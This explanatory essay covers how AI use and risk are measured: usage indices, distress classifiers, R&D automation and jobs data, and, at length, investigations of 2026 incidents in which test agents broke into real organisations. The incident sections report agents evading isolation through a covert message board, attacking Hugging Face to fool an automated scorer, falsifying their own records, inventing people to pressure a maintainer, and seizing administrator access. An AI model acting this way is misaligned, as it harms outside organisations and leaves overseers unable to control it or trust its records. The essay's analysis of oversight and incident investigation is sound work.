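People have too many conversations with Claude for staff to read, and many users would object to staff reading them. Anthropic therefore takes a sample and has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in it. The questions cover how complex the task was, what level of skill it involved, whether it was for work, education or personal use, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether Claude succeeded. Software also groups similar requests, such as those about recipes or taxes. Staff can study the totals without seeing individual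 conversations.

The privacy protection makes labelling mistakes harder to notice, because nobody compares the label with the conversation. Claude's judgment of whether it succeeded is also doubtful, because it is assessing its own work and a user who gives up may close the window without saying so.

Developers watch their agents in much the same way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's software checked more than a billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Some of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, and the count leaves out any harmful ones that the software let through.

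### What people do with Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but for the one published in June 2026, Anthropic sampled some conversations every day, which let it follow changes from hour to hour (Anthropic, 2026). Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

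Results that confirm what is already known, such as that people cook in the evening, are a useful check on the method, since a classifier that missed the effect of the tax deadline on usage would be hard to trust on anything less obvious.

The same report classifies what Claude produced, most commonly explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). It also compares ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When people wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Surveys are unlikely to measure this well, because few people remember how many times they corrected a draft.

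The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an earlier report that estimated how often Claude succeeds at tasks. The report used one million chat conversations and one million transcripts from business customers' software, all from November 2025. In the business transcripts, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks of around 3.5 hours. In chat, Anthropic estimated that it would fall to 50% at about 19 hours, probably because users can correct the model as they go.

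These figures resemble METR's time horizon, but people choose which tasks to bring and tend to pick ones they expect the model to complete. Claude also estimated both how long the tasks would take a person and whether they succeeded. Even so, failures were frequent enough that Anthropic lowered its economic forecast. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American labour productivity. It reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for essential work that AI can't speed up.

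The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* covers the next report, which is based on a million conversations from February 2026. In that report, people who had used Claude for longer got better results. They may have learned to use it better. But people who got poor results may also have stopped using it, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had learned anything.

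Anthropic began surveying users in April 2026 to find out what happens outside their chats with Claude, and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their records of use. The people who handed over the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic can't rule out that this is because enthusiasts delegate more. The sample is also far from typical. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

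OpenAI's older study of ordinary use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to sort about 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of them. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Claude's weekday figure for personal use is half that. The studies have different dates and categories, but the companies also have different customers, so a claim about how people use "AI" based on one company's records may be badly wrong for another company's users.

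### Users in mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published numbers that no hospital, survey or regulator could have produced. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. The Decoder applied these shares to roughly 800 million weekly users:

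0.07% × 800 million = 560,000 people

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week.

The bigger uncertainty comes from the classifier. It makes two kinds of error: it misses some people in distress, and it flags some people who are fine. The share of real cases it catches is its recall. The share of other people it wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. If the published figure is simply the share of users that the classifier flagged, the true share would be:

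true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

OpenAI's announcement gives neither rate. The table shows how much they matter, using invented values.

| Recall | People wrongly flagged | Psychosis or mania, per week | Suicidal planning or intent, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
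| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 2.2 million |
| 80% | 5 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 1.0 million |

If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 people, it would flag about 400,000 people a week by mistake. They would make up most of the 560,000 people flagged for psychosis or mania, but only a third of the 1.2 million flagged for suicidal planning. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. OpenAI may also have already corrected for some of these errors.

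Even 200,000 people a week is a lot, so the figures still indicate the size of the problem, though not its cause. Some people have manic episodes or suicidal thoughts whatever software they use, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or did neither. To find out, a researcher would need to follow the same people over time, along with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

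OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by about 65% in real traffic, but the announcement doesn't include the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer. OpenAI published scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, including 92% for the updated model on psychosis and mania, but warned that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

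### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Developers also study how their own staff use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

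Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August, Mint reports. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

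If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, lenient rating is unlikely to explain the jump from 1% to 26%. But the percentage could rise even if Claude took over none of the work that people led. Suppose people on a team lead 100 tasks, and the team then gets Claude agents, which take on 35 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. If every task counts equally, Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. Agents may also leave fuller written records than people do, which would make their share look larger to a rater who reads only the records.

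The 26% of the work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. It could go much faster than this if AI also helps people with the remaining work, or hardly faster than before if everyone ends up waiting for the same scarce chips.

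Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. The company had not found a sustained doubling. Its August risk report placed its July models below the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models had already crossed that early-warning threshold.

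METR then looked at the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Thezvi quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released.

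On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based that decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Although the share of work that Claude leads had risen at least 26-fold in six months, Anthropic still could not clearly see a doubling in what worried it most.

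### A reworded question

Governments have no such index for the rest of the economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that say yes depends heavily on the wording of the question. About 10% said yes when asked about using AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which would include writing emails or advertisements, about 18% said yes. By July 2026, eight months later, the figure was 22%.

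Of the twelve-point rise across the two series, eight points came with the new wording. The other four are real growth on an unchanged question, an increase of about a fifth in eight months. Joining the two series would wrongly suggest that the use of AI had more than doubled.

The Census figure also counts firms, not how much they use AI. A bakery that asks a chatbot to improve its menu counts as one firm that uses AI, and so does Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Managers who answer for a large company may not know how staff use AI through personal accounts. The survey is useful for tracking the spread of AI as long as the question stays the same, but it can't show whether AI made a firm more productive or led it to employ fewer people.

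### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence on employment is the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI has reduced employment in general.

The first version of the study, in 2025, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Payroll records are much better than a small survey for studying a narrow age group because they cover millions of workers and don't depend on anyone's memory. The economists also compared workers within the same firms, so that if a company cut jobs of every kind because it was losing money, those cuts wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI.

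A job counts as "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks, or if people in similar jobs use AI for them. But the payroll records don't show which employers actually used AI. The 19% is also a relative gap, so employment growth in the less exposed jobs can widen it.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Jobs that AI can do are mostly computer jobs, which people can often do from home. Beginners learn much of their work from colleagues nearby, so employers whose experienced staff work from home may prefer not to hire beginners. This would hurt young workers in nearly the same occupations as AI would, at nearly the same time. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. Remote work could still have caused part of the gap.

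Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates, but that can be consistent with a fall in employment in highly exposed jobs. Suppose that one young graduate in ten would normally work in a highly exposed job, and that employment in those jobs falls by 19%. About 1.9 graduates in every 100 would lose or miss out on such a job. If three-quarters of them found other work, unemployment among young graduates would rise by about half a percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. Graduates who go back to university or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Wu's result makes a collapse in work for graduates very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller shift from better entry-level jobs to worse ones.

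Anthropic's own staffing records supply what the payroll data lack, though only for one company. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its agents did more work, and that hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy. The records show when each employee began to use new tools, so the researchers could follow the same people over time, and they found that output rose with adoption. This rise cannot be explained by the best employees adopting first, but people may have taken up the tools when they had more to do. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer, since most companies neither sell AI nor grow as it has.

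### More code, and how much more software

Programming should show the effects of AI early, since programmers adopted it quickly and their work leaves a detailed public and private record. In one study of companies' software output, the number of pull requests was 2.09 times its baseline. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review and add to a project. By itself, this ratio doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes since the baseline, such as hiring or new rules on how to submit work. Agents may also split the same work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without adding any software.

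Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, programmers were producing more than twice as much coding activity per release as before.

The extra activity could still be useful. Programmers may have tested more or fixed faults that users never noticed, and a release can be bigger or better than the last. People also have to decide what to build and check each release, and these steps don't get faster because there is more code. The Decoder reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that employees outside the technical teams would also need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

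Of these measures, downloads come closest to showing how much other people value software, but they respond slowly, and a person who already has a good calendar program doesn't need another. The study gives stronger evidence than a simple count could that AI caused the rise in activity. It also shows that activity greatly overstates what reaches users, though it doesn't show how much of the difference is waste.

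Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The figures on releases above give them a reason to, because coding activity grew several times faster than finished software, which makes it doubtful that each line is worth as much as before.

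### Data that researchers still lack

To find out whether AI widened the gap for young workers, economists need to know how much each employer used it, for which tasks and from what month. They could then compare hiring at similar firms that adopted it at different times. Developers have most of the data on use in their customer records, and payroll companies have the hiring figures, but researchers have no routine way to link the two. Anthropic's linked survey showed that a developer can connect records of use to people's answers while protecting their privacy, though Anthropic surveyed its own customers and used its own questions.

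Published totals also need error rates. OpenAI could have made its distress figures far more useful by reporting how often clinicians agreed with its classifier on a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones. Researchers with supervised access to such a sample could check this themselves. At present, researchers mostly depend on what companies volunteer or, in a few places, must share by law.

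It is also hard to compare one developer with another. Only Anthropic has an R&D Automation Index. It wants other companies to publish similar figures, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as a task and who should rate it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes companies' disclosures about automated AI research as patchy and voluntary, much as Pistillo and colleagues do.

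More access doesn't always produce evidence that others can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a much weaker one for withholding a classifier's error rate or the number of firms in an industry that use a product, since neither would teach a competitor how to train a better model.

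## Investigations of incidents

Developers choose which records of use to publish, but they have less choice after a serious failure, because someone harmed outside the company may disclose it first. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into real organisations' computer systems when they were supposed to be taking tests. The investigations that followed produced some of the most detailed public evidence on how such agents behave and how long their developers can take to notice a break-in.

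### What one failure shows

An incident shows that a failure happens outside simulations. When GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects, AISI couldn't tell whether it would attack real ones too. A break-in at a real company leaves no such doubt, whether or not the agents believed the company was real.

Investigators of an incident can work out how often that failure happens only if they know how many chances the model had to fail and whether they have found every failure. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12.

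The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, though both come from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's total includes every run with a possible route to the internet, while AISI's covers a single hard exercise, run with internet access and without the usual filters. Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT users get.

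Public registers of incidents can't supply the missing rate either, because they include only incidents that somebody has made public. A register's count may rise because companies have become more open, or stay low because nobody has looked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of these registers. Its entry on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a warning that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

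### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym hacking exercises on several models that had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Most of the agents that caused the incident were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another.

Some OpenAI staff had known since late May that this separation was failing. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using such a board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

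On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in the software service that hosted the board. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. But the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

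OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, as Axios describes it, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible.

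OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had also been breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity on the company's network, where agents had gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets. The investigation led to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the moment of discovery as when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

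The victim had therefore shut the agents out a week before OpenAI, their developer, knew what they had done. By the time it found out, 23 days had passed since the June alert and about eight weeks since its own team's observation in May. OpenAI had the information in time, but the people who had it either didn't recognise its importance or didn't pass it to those who could stop the tests. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

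OpenAI had software that reads agents' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

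### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

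Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Many wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. OpenAI also found agents that refused for the same reasons, so copies of one model did not all behave alike in similar situations.

According to the investigators, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were stuck on such exercises. They had already worked out the hidden text that would count as an answer, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the exercise did not include that check, so the attack could not have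 improved the agents' scores.

In late July, the usual explanation was that the agents had been looking for answers. Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation in an article on Hugging Face's technical report and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could describe what the agents did on its servers, but only OpenAI had the chains of thought and most of the messages that showed what the agents were trying to achieve.

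The evidence for this motive is fairly strong, because the agents' messages to one another fit their actions. OpenAI's analysis also supports the link with impossible exercises. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises before the incident, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198.

### Six days and seven questions

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on 29 July that they would spend two days at its offices and answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misconduct.

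The initial two days were not enough. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators say the return visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly, and they praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and finding data during a busy period.

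The investigators could not send any prompts to the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling the model was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented anyone from putting the model back in a similar situation to measure how often it would do the same thing, which one incident can't show.

The terms also excluded the earlier misconduct in training, the break-in at OpenAI, the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The break-in is a serious omission. Axios reports that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, used material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. OpenAI released Astra eight days after the two reports came out. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI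 has said Astra was not involved in the incident. But the outside investigators had no mandate to check anything that happened after 13 July.

They also could not investigate why the model had learned to act this way. According to Axios, OpenAI's report suggests that training was partly to blame. In one training run, agents whose tools weren't working increasingly exploited weaknesses in their surroundings, and some were rewarded for it. This explanation is plausible, and more credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, but it comes from OpenAI alone.

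OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, while their private version had more than 100. It also cut some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing from OpenAI.

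They also admit they knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting it and negotiating the redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what outsiders examine. OpenAI did have that control, but this doesn't make the findings unreliable. The report is unflattering, describing hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another firm, so the company probably did not soften it much. The choice of questions and dates limited what the public learned far more than the redactions did.

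### More records than people could read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each. Even if the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65 working years.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. Sol missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also summarized a case in which an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to check the summary, suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the submission.

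Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had deliberately misled them, but could not rule it out. Sol had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they checked what they could by hand. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that Sol's results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Agents had also falsified actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that the record differed from what they had done. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators could have missed more skilful ones. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the system to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that any agent did so.

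To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a record of slightly more than 90% of the activity. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore approximate, but missing or false records could hardly affect the overall picture. Anecdotes about single agents are less reliable, because the investigators often had to rely on what Sol selected and how it summarized it.

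### How other cases came to light

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The time it took to notice such cases varied widely.

| Case | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI traced an alert on its own network to the same agents | 9 days until OpenAI knew |
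| OpenAI's agents at the Australian government's Medicare portal, 18 June | Notice on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | 85 to 114 days for the earliest, depending on its date in April |
| Google's case | Google confirmed it after press reports | Unclear |
| Agents in AISI's own test, 25–28 July | AISI's network monitoring raised an alert | 3 days |

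Anthropic's case shows that a developer can overlook breaches by its own models that are recorded in its files. The models had been working in or with a test environment run by the testing company Irregular, and treated real systems as part of the exercise. The transcript of the earliest breach had been available for about three months before Anthropic found it. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and had found all three breaches by the next day. It suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

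The affected organisations weren't much better at noticing the break-ins. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three did not know Claude had broken in. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts when it did, and those two might never have found out.

The cluster of disclosures in July and August came partly from companies searching old records after the first disclosure. At least one of the breaches they found dated from April, so the cluster does not necessarily reflect a sudden change in how models behave, though more capable and persistent models probably contributed. A developer that has announced no incidents may not have searched for them.

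### An evaluator's own incident

AISI noticed its incident fastest, although it had helped to cause the incident. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the models what they were forbidden to do online.

On 28 July its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It published an account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

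AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from these actions, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

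Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and files with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent.

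AISI's explanation resembles the one for the Hugging Face incident. Errors in the instructions for some runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But that can't be the whole cause, because other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI also blames its own planning. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough.

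AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding checks that every task has a permitted solution. It is also building monitoring that can block actions during a test, because general network monitoring had detected the agents' actions only afterwards. In Muncaster (2026), *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. In October AISI published an update on its security changes and a separate study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. It had also announced plans for METR to review the incident.

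### The comparison with air accidents

After a serious air accident in the United States, the airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency independent of the airlines and the aviation regulator. The board decides what to investigate, can compel people to hand over evidence, and writes its own report. Engineers from the manufacturer usually help because they know the aircraft best. The investigators' reliance on OpenAI's staff was therefore not a flaw in itself. But an aircraft manufacturer can't choose the questions or the dates, or delete passages from the findings.

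No law required an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the attack did not trigger a mandatory report, and the six-day visit was the only external investigation. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, but a state prosecutor is looking for violations of the law. Air safety investigators, by contrast, are supposed to leave blame to others, partly so that people will speak to them frankly.

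Aviation investigators also work in stages. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days, and the final report often takes more than a year. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed a similar process for AI. A quick investigation would establish the basic facts, followed by a search for root causes that could take weeks or months and would need deep access. This second stage would trace the misconduct to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies work. At Hugging Face, the outside investigators completed most of the first stage, but the terms they worked under ruled out the second.

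OpenAI's agents altered parts of the record that investigators later relied on, something an aircraft can't do to its flight recorder. Developers could reduce this problem by copying logs, as they are made, to a system that the agents can't reach. Aviation regulators can also calculate accidents per million departures, because airlines count their flights. AI developers count test runs, but they have no common definition of a run in which something could have gone wrong, as the figures from Anthropic and AISI show.

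Aviation is a poor analogy for detecting incidents, because a missing airliner is obvious within hours, whereas an agent can break into an organisation without either its developer or the victim noticing. A duty to report incidents would therefore have done little about the breach in April unless Anthropic had also been required to search its transcripts.

Confidential reporting helps aviation catch events that could easily go unnoticed. American pilots and controllers can report near misses to a programme run by NASA, which looks for patterns and warns others. OpenAI's internal team saw something like a near miss in late May, when agents were already reaching the internet but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. The leaders handling the outage in July still did not understand what that team had seen.

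## What developers disclose, and the laws that require it

Most outsiders never see an agent's transcripts. They learn about a new model mainly from its system card, which the developer writes and usually publishes on the day of release. The longest cards are more than 200 pages.

A card usually outlines how the developer trained the model, describes the safeguards, and reports tests of the model's dangerous abilities, its resistance to harmful requests and its behavior as an agent. It may also include outside evaluators' findings, even unwelcome ones, such as Apollo Research's doubts about what its own tests of GPT-6 Astra could show. But the developer chooses which tests to run and report, so a reader can't tell what it left out.

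### From test scores to a threshold

The most consequential part of a card is the developer's judgement of how close the model is to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers set thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. A model that approaches a threshold needs better protection against theft of its weights and tighter limits on what users can get from it.

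The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

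No test directly measures whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer has to turn the threshold's definition into tasks, decide which results would be worrying, run the tests with refusals switched off, and then infer from the scores what the model could do in the real world. Failing easy tasks after a serious effort at elicitation is fairly good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing them proves little because the real task is harder. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, so everyone involved answers to the company that wants to sell the model.

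As models improve, they pass all the easy tests. The developer can then run a long trial to find out whether the danger is real, or apply the safeguards without knowing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns giving people with basic technical training significant help with known types of weapon, and the higher one concerns novel weapons, which could do much more damage. Anthropic treats the model as having reached only the lower threshold.

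The judgement that the higher threshold has not been reached needs much stronger evidence than the judgement that the lower one has. Treating the lower threshold as reached doesn't require proof that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help, and the largest public trial, which used mid-2025 models, found no significant effect on beginners in a laboratory. If Anthropic is wrong about the lower threshold, some biologists get needless refusals, whereas an error about the higher one means that a model that could help experts make something new is on sale with safeguards meant for a lesser danger. Sceptical readers therefore have most reason to examine the evidence for "not reached".

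### Astra and the word "Critical"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause followed from the framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

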